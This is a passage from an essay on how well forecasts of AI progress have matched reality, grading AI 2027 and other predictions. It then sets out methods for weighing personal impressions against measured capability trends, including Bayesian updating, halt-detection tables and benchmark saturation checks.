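The best-known forecast of very fast progress is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and others at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, in which AI automates its own research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's numbers for 2025 with the real ones and found that events had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised this to about 75%. At those rates, a year of the scenario takes about 16 to 18 months.

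The result depends on how one averages. Counting each prediction equally, instead of each category of prediction, gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84% for 2025, although the authors think this the worse method. The individual results also vary a lot:

- The scenario had SWE-bench Verified at 85% by mid-2025, and the best real score was 74.5%.
- OpenAI's revenue reached an annual rate of about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion predicted.
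- OpenAI's value reached $500 billion in October 2025, about four months late.
- AI's contribution to AI research was behind, mainly because the authors now think they had overestimated it at the start.
- Time horizons ran at 1.04 times the pace of the authors' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the graph they published, which contained an error.

The lower figure for time horizons is fairer because readers saw the graph. Letting forecasters grade themselves is also generous, but these two published their predictions and scores, so anyone can check them.

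*AI 2027* described the course of events its authors considered most likely, not their median forecast. Delays can be much longer than speedups, so the most likely date for a milestone comes before the median date, by which it has a 50% chance of happening. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of programming was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

Forecasting progress a third too fast is also a small error by this field's standards. In August 2025, Todd expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% in 2030, but they reached 94% in about a year, so progress on that test was roughly four times as fast as he had forecast.

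Company leaders also tended to predict progress too early. Todd suggests that when they promised something within six months, assuming it would take six to 18 would have worked pretty well. This adjustment works for products and abilities that were close at hand, but not for the boldest claims, such as Elon Musk's statement in December 2024 that AI would probably surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025.

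The worst misses concern jobs. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website, lists five well-known predictions that had come due by September 2026 and counts four as failures. One was Musk's, and another was by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who thought radiologists would be obsolete by 2021. Hinton inferred from one skill, reading scans, that an occupation involving many others would disappear. The other two were Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

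The verdict on Altman's prediction depends on what it means for agents to join the workforce, since Andrej Karpathy was giving them about 80% of his programming by December 2025. The site also chooses the "loudest" predictions, so we can't infer from their one-in-five success rate how often company leaders are right in general. Some of the leaders' largest claims are still unresolved, including Amodei's from May 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years.

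### Money, jobs and public opinion

People who underestimated test scores often underestimated revenue too. In the 2025 survey, the median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of the year was $16 billion, but the true figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey itself, which gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. But revenue grew almost fivefold from the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion, and even the more optimistic respondents expected it only to triple, which would have brought it to $19 billion. Superforecasters on the expert panel later expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027* was too low, putting the largest company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about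 $65 billion.

By contrast, the survey's respondents overestimated public concern. They thought 2% of Americans would name computers or advances in technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected little effect on GDP or total employment by now, and so far they have been right. Predictions of mass unemployment or vanishing professions by dates now past were too early.

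Epoch AI suggests that forecasters did worse on such effects because they had less good data to extrapolate. That is probably part of the reason, but revenue has a long record and they still missed it by half. A better distinction may be how many people have to change what they do. A company can buy more AI within a month, and its spending immediately becomes another company's revenue. An unemployment rate of 10% would require thousands of employers to reorganise their work and let people go. Forecasters who inferred what employers would do directly from what a model can do usually predicted changes too early.

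### How the questions shape the verdict

Forecasters could look pessimistic partly because of the questions they answer. Researchers write benchmarks that current models fail, so scores start near the bottom. A forecast of 12.7% on MATH could be at most 12.7 points too high but as much as 87 points too low. Benchmarks also cover tasks with clear answers, where AI has improved fastest. Cotra admits that she chose her milestones partly because they were easy to specify, and that this favours AI.

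Results differed on a broader set of questions. In 2016, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. After the release of ChatGPT, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their forecasts "just right" overall. AI had begun writing high-school essays, but it could not yet fold laundry or match people at Angry Birds. The article came out before most of the surprises in mathematics, so its assessment might be less favorable today. Even so, a list that includes tasks like folding laundry is a fairer test of general foresight than a list of exams.

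A question's deadline can affect how good its forecasters look as much as its topic does. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance at 1% on clearthis and Caracoa's question *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, which had a deadline in mid-2025, and they were right. If the question had run until the end of 2026, the same low opinion of AI's mathematics could have made them look foolish. Steinhardt's forecasters would also have seemed far more competent if the MATH question had closed a day earlier.

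A data series can also stop before the forecasting question based on it closes. METR published no more time horizons on its old tasks after Mythos Preview. If only published figures count, the panel's forecast of about three and a half hours could look accurate because nobody measured the later models.

The misses on MATH and FrontierMath still count as errors, because the forecasters knew the questions and the deadlines and could have allowed for how far a low score can rise. But the evidence that experts underestimate AI comes from benchmarks and mathematics, and we shouldn't assume that the same is true for robots or the labour market.

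### Does accuracy now say anything about 2040?

So far, people who forecast short-term AI progress well have not agreed about the long term, so we can't use their accuracy to decide which long-term view to trust. In the persuasion tournament, the correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of each long-term risk was close to zero. In the survey for 2025, people who expected machines to outdo humans at everything by 2030 forecast about as well as those who expected it later.

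Two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and disagree about what the scores mean. For example, Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, argues that transformative AI is decades away, and a crucial difference between him and Lifland is how well they think benchmarks track progress toward it. An accurate forecast of FrontierMath scores can't settle that disagreement.

The evidence for no connection is weak. Only a few of the 38 questions were about AI, so it is hard to tell skill at forecasting AI from luck. A stronger test will come by 2030, the deadline for a question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%.

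Since then the superforecasters, who had been furthest off in the tournament, have rightly revised their views the most. Those who answered the panel's question about AI's impact by 2040 in both 2025 and 2026 raised their estimates about twice as much as the experts did. The superforecasters' median date for artificial general intelligence, if it comes this century, is now 2047, three years before the experts'.

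Long-range forecasts take years to check. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to the largest risks because feedback is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Philip Tetlock and others tested predictions that experts had made in 1988 and 1997. They did not finish the analysis until 2023.

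AI systems may soon forecast AI progress themselves. Steinhardt ended his 2022 review by wondering whether models, then much worse than people at forecasting, could improve as fast as they had at mathematics. Four years later, they have nearly caught up. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie. A year earlier, the gap was 20 points. These contests use ordinary questions that resolve within months, and *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) notes that nobody yet knows how well AI forecasts on other kinds of questions. An AI forecaster that extrapolates from the past could make the same mistake about AI in 2040 that the superforecasters made about AI in 2025.

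## How should a forecaster weigh an impression against a measured trend?

Someone who has used the newest AI models for three months and noticed no improvement has some evidence that progress has stalled, and a chart that is still rising is evidence that it hasn't. Studies in psychology, medicine and business on combining a person's judgement with a statistical forecast favour starting from the chart and departing from it only rarely, and for strong reasons.

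### Judgement against formulas

*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) is a meta-analysis of 136 studies in which experts and formulas predicted the same facts about people's health or behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. But in the few studies that compared doctors with simple rules for diagnosing illness, the rules were rarely better.

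A formula gives the same fact the same weight every time, while a person's weights shift with mood or the last case they saw. This consistency helps in combining information, not in gathering it, and a formula can include a person's rating as an input. An impression of AI can therefore be useful, but it is safer to decide how much it should count before knowing whether it would raise or lower the forecast.

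The psychologist Paul Meehl described the standard case for overruling a formula. A formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema this week, as he nearly always does, but we learn that he has just broken his leg. We should overrule the formula because the broken leg makes the trip very unlikely and the formula doesn't include it. A forecaster would have similar grounds to overrule a trend in AI progress if a law stopped all large training runs, but not if the latest model just seemed a bit dull.

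In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) studied more than 60,000 sales forecasts from four companies. Software extrapolated past sales, and staff could then adjust the forecast for something they knew about, such as a coming promotion. In three of the companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often made forecasts worse. Lowering a forecast was much more likely to help than raising it.

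*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the study, suggests why small adjustments do badly. Staff at the three manufacturers got the direction right 74% of the time when they raised a forecast by a lot, but only 55% of the time when they raised it by a little. At the fourth company, a retailer, small increases were in the right direction only 36% of the time. The researchers assume that people make large adjustments only when they trust their information, and hedge with small ones when they don't. They recommend leaving the forecast alone when the information is weak.

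The preference for strong reasons probably applies to AI too, but the direction of the bias may differ. The sales staff were too optimistic, whereas most forecasters of AI test scores have guessed too low. Sales staff also get new results every week or month, so they have far more chances to learn whether their adjustments help. Individuals in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament also failed to beat simple extrapolation, but only a few of the 38 questions scored so far were about AI, so this is weak evidence about AI forecasts.

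### From a feeling to a forecast

Suppose that in December 2026 a user feels that AI has stalled. She can turn this into a forecast in five steps:

1. Restate the feeling as a claim with a measure and a date. "AI has hit a wall" might become "the best score on Epoch's capability index at the end of 2027 will be below 177". Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2, the record holder, a score of 174 in November, and the extra three points allow for revisions.
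2. Work out what the trend predicts for that date.
3. List the reasons to expect something else, in both directions. Leave out any that were equally true while the trend was forming, because the trend already includes their effect.
4. Adjust the prediction by a stated amount, which can be zero, and give a range.
5. When the date comes, score the adjusted forecast and the unadjusted trend.

The claim also needs a rule for changes in the measure. For example, on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on forecasts, the question *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* uses the latest official scores if Epoch changes its method. The person who settles the question can adjust the scores if their meaning has changed.

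The second step takes some judgment, because Fable 5.2 scored higher than the trend predicted. A line that passes through GPT-5 and rises 15 points a year reaches only about 169 on the day Fable 5.2 came out. By the end of 2027 that line reaches 186, but adding 15 points a year to Fable 5.2's own score gives 191. The user might settle on 188 or 189. An earlier date would be harder to use, because the line reaches only 178 by the end of June 2027. The record could rise by just four points in nearly eight months without falling below the long-run trend, so a flat stretch after an unusually large jump is weak evidence of a plateau.

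Suppose the forecaster starts from 188, then subtracts 5 points because she expects the gains from reinforcement learning to shrink, and forecasts 183. If the result is 180, her adjustment cut the error from 8 points to 3. If it is 190, the adjustment raised the error from 2 to 7. One result is little evidence about her judgement, but after a dozen or so she can begin to see whether her reasons improve her forecasts. People don't always learn from such feedback. Fildes and his co-authors cite an experiment in which forecasters kept adjusting even though a display showed them that it was making their forecasts worse and costing them money.

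Cotra followed most of these steps when she forecast time horizons for 2026, giving a median of 24 hours and a 20th percentile of about 15. The forecast was too low, but she could find the step that failed because she had written down how she reached it.

### How far one impression should move the estimate

The forecaster also has to decide how much to believe people who say that progress has stopped. She could reasonably start with a 15% chance that the best models have really stopped improving, because the best score on Epoch's index was nearly flat for about one of the almost five years since early 2022, and that year came before the pace picked up.

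A friend then tells her that the newest models seem no better than last year's. By Bayes' rule, the effect on her estimate depends on how likely the friend would be to say this in each case. Suppose the friend would say it 90% of the time if there were a plateau, and 60% of the time if there weren't, because he sets easy tasks and uses a free model. The chance of a plateau is now

(0.15 × 0.9) / (0.15 × 0.9 + 0.85 × 0.6) = 0.135 / 0.645,

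or 21%. It has risen by only six points because the friend would probably have complained anyway.

A more demanding observer would be less likely to miss real progress, so the same complaint would count for more. The percentages in this table are illustrative guesses:

| Observer | Sees no progress, if there is a plateau | Sees no progress, if there isn't | Chance of a plateau after "no progress" | Chance of a plateau after "progress" |
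|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks, free model | 90% | 60% | 21% | 4% |
| Hard tasks, free model | 90% | 40% | 28% | 3% |
| Hard tasks, best models | 90% | 20% | 44% | 2% |
| The same, judged blind | 90% | 5% | 76% | 2% |

In the top row, a report of progress moves the estimate much further than a complaint does, because someone who sets easy tasks rarely notices an improvement. This depends on the friend not imagining progress. If hype led him to see an improvement 30% of the time during a plateau, instead of 10%, his complaint would raise the chance of a plateau to only 17%.

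Five such complaints would raise the estimate to 57% if they were independent, but they seldom are. Five friends who ask the same free model for recipes will all miss the same progress for the same reason, so the fifth complaint adds almost nothing to the first. A wave of complaints after a release can therefore be much weaker evidence than the same number of independent complaints.

A forecaster can update on measurements in the same way. Suppose the impression of an expert who sets hard tasks for the best models has raised the estimated probability of a plateau from 15% to 44%, and then a new model scores on the trend line. If that would happen 70% of the time without a plateau and 10% of the time with one, the estimate falls to about 10%. The expert's impression still matters, because without it the same score would have lowered the estimate from 15% to about 2%.

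### How long a real halt would take to appear

If the best models stopped improving tomorrow, the measured series would stay close to their trends for months. The table gives the gap that would open up at different rates of progress:

| Series and earlier pace | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index, 15 points a year | 3.8 points | 7.5 points | 15 points |
| Index, 19 points a year | 4.8 points | 9.5 points | 19 points |
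| Time horizon, doubling every 131 days | 1.6 times too short | 2.6 times | 6.9 times |
| Time horizon, doubling every 89 days | 2.0 times too short | 4.1 times | 17 times |

The best score rose by an average of 19 points a year from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2, but that includes the recent jump, so 15 is the safer assumption. The index and the time horizon agree fairly well at the slower rates. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so 7.5 points would correspond to a 2.8-fold increase.

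A gap of 7.5 points is nearly as large as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which Epoch AI puts at about 8 points. But the published interval for one leading model, Claude Fable 5, is 6.5 points wide, so after six months the gap would be only slightly wider than the uncertainty about a single score. Intervals can shrink later, as Epoch's did for Gemini 3 Pro, from 6.8 points in one version of the index to 3.8 in another with more recent data. A halt might therefore be easier to date a year afterwards than while it was happening.

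Direct comparisons between models are more precise. With its new scoring method, Epoch AI gives a 99% chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, though their scores are only about three points apart, or ten weeks of progress. If several new models came out over four or five months and none had much more than an even chance of beating the old leader, that would be a strong sign that progress had halted. As of July 2026, according to Epoch, no leader since GPT-4 had stayed on top for much more than three months, so a lead of four or five months would itself be unusual.

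A halt in progress would take longer to show up in time horizons. The top of the interval for Claude Mythos Preview is 3.4 times its central estimate, and a trend that doubles every 131 days would need nearly eight months to pass that point.

A slowdown is harder to detect than a halt. If progress fell to half its old pace, the index would be 7.5 points behind the old trend after a year, a gap that a halt would produce in six months. Critics who announced a slowdown within weeks of GPT-5's release may have guessed correctly, but nobody could have known that from the index or from a few weeks' use.

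### When to distrust the trend

A forecaster should trust the trend less when the test is nearly saturated. METR (2026) reports that its results depend more on choices in the analysis as its tasks saturate. Fixing one mistake in the curve fitting lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, or about six weeks of progress, and affected older models less. Such a mistake distorts the most recent part of the trend, where a forecaster looks for a change.

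An index postpones the problem of saturated benchmarks but doesn't remove it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that a model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to be included, because scores near either end are weak evidence of ability. A perfect score would imply infinite ability under the index's formula, so Epoch treats 100% as 99.9%. On the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, a score of 99.9% would put a model 33 index points above the test's difficulty, while 99% would put it 22 points above. Other tests dilute the effect, but *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) identifies the choice of 99.9% as a weakness. A forecaster can quickly check for saturation by counting the tests on which the leading model still scores between 10% and 90%.

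A change of method can also look like a change in the pace of progress. When METR (2026) adopted a new task suite, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Estimated growth in time horizons rose from tenfold a year to 17-fold, though the models were the same. Epoch's scores also change as new results come in. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave Astra 166 and Fable 5.1 164, but by 23 October they had 169 and 166. Comparing Astra's later score with Fable 5.1's earlier one would give a lead of five points instead of two or three. Taking both scores from the same version of the index avoids this error.

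Slower growth in computing capacity is a weaker reason to forecast below the trend than it seems. Epoch AI estimates that the amount of AI computing capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold a year in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Over the same period, progress on the index sped up. Better algorithms and more reinforcement learning may have more than made up for the slower growth in chips, or new chips may affect capabilities only after a delay. A forecaster who had lowered their forecast in 2024 because of computing capacity alone would have adjusted in the wrong direction. Epoch also sees hints of a further slowdown in capacity growth, but these aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

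A forecaster has better reason to depart from the trend when someone explains why an input has helped so far and when it will stop helping. *METR Time Horizons*, for example, predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. A forecaster could reasonably subtract several points on that basis, then check whether the share has risen.

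The trend is least useful for work that the tests leave out. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it found is concentrated in mathematics and programming. Someone forecasting progress in legal strategy or the choice of research projects should use a measure of that work, even a rough one, and give a much wider range. If no measure exists, an expert's impression may be the best evidence available, and programming scores are no reason to dismiss it.

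### Making impressions more useful

People who use a model closely can find failures that nobody thought to test for. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, with about as much background information as a new employee would get. The leading models did best on well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, and fell short at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. A mathematics score would not have shown this. A single bad failure can also rule out a use, whatever the average score. For example, a hospital can't accept a system that occasionally invents a dose.

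Such findings are mostly about the level of ability. To learn about how fast models are improving, the user has to repeat the same observation with different models, and a private test set works better for this than memory. The user collects perhaps 30 tasks from real work, writes down what a good answer must contain, and keeps the tasks off the internet. The user then gives every new model the same tasks with the same instructions and settings, and saves the answers.

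Some of the tasks should be too hard for any current model. In Epoch's tests with the card game Slay the Spire, it took six months for the best models to go from struggling to win at all to winning more than 90% of games at the basic difficulty. A tester who used only that setting would see almost no progress from then on. At the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of games and top human players win about 85%, which leaves plenty of room to measure further progress. Epoch also tested the models on the game's 2026 sequel, which their training data covered less, to check that their results didn't depend on training data about the original.

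Users can also run their own blind comparisons. A colleague or a short program can put the old and new models' answers side by side in random order, and the user picks the better one before learning which model wrote it. If the two models were equally good, the new one would win at least 15 of 20 comparisons only about 2% of the time. To have a good chance of a statistically significant result, the user needs about 30 comparisons if the new model's answers are better 75% of the time, and about 85 if they are better 65% of the time. For factual tasks, it helps to check which answer is right before judging which reads better.

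METR applied the same idea to working with a model by randomly assigning people to use either Opus 4.6 or Fable 5 for the same task. A small company could copy this with a few staff in an afternoon, but it would need more people or a very large effect to learn much.

Dated notes are the easiest method and probably the most neglected. A useful note records the model, its settings, the task and the result, such as "12 March, free version, got 4 of 10 invoices wrong." It should also include a guess about when a model will manage the task. If a user guessed 2030 and a new model gets all ten right in December, they will find it hard to believe that nothing has changed. If the new model still gets four wrong, their complaint that nothing has changed deserves more attention than one based on a vague memory.

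### The objection that trends end

Every exponential trend in the physical world ends, and we can't learn when by extrapolating it. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of the time-horizon data, found that four kinds of curve, including one that levels off, fit equally well but give very different forecasts. With steady exponential growth, AI would reach tasks that take a person 125 years between June 2031 and October 2033. With one of the accelerating curves, it would do so between July 2028 and March 2032.

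The early slowdown in an S-shaped curve is hard to detect. In the usual S-curve, the percentage growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. When task length is a tenth of its ceiling, it grows only 10% more slowly than at the start, so a doubling time of 131 days has lengthened to 146. METR's interval for the doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days, so nobody could reliably detect the difference. Yet if a forecaster extended the early trend from that point, the forecast would be 1.7 times the actual value after 13 months and about seven times the actual value after 26.

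The objection is a good reason to distrust long extrapolations and to widen the range for later dates, but a poor reason to expect a halt next year. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a crude rule for cases where we know only how long something has lasted. If it has lasted *T* years, the chance that it lasts at least another *t* years is *T*/(*T* + *t*). Time horizons have been growing exponentially for about seven years, so the rule gives an 88% chance that the trend lasts another year and a 50% chance that it lasts another seven. The implied 12% chance of an end within a year is close to the 15% in the Bayesian example. We know more about AI than the age of its trend, so these figures are only a starting point.

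To improve on that starting point, a sceptic has to name a limit and say when AI will reach it. Dettmers did both in December 2025, when he predicted that scaling had one or two years left because of the price and performance of chips. His forecast may be wrong, but anyone will be able to check it by the end of 2027.
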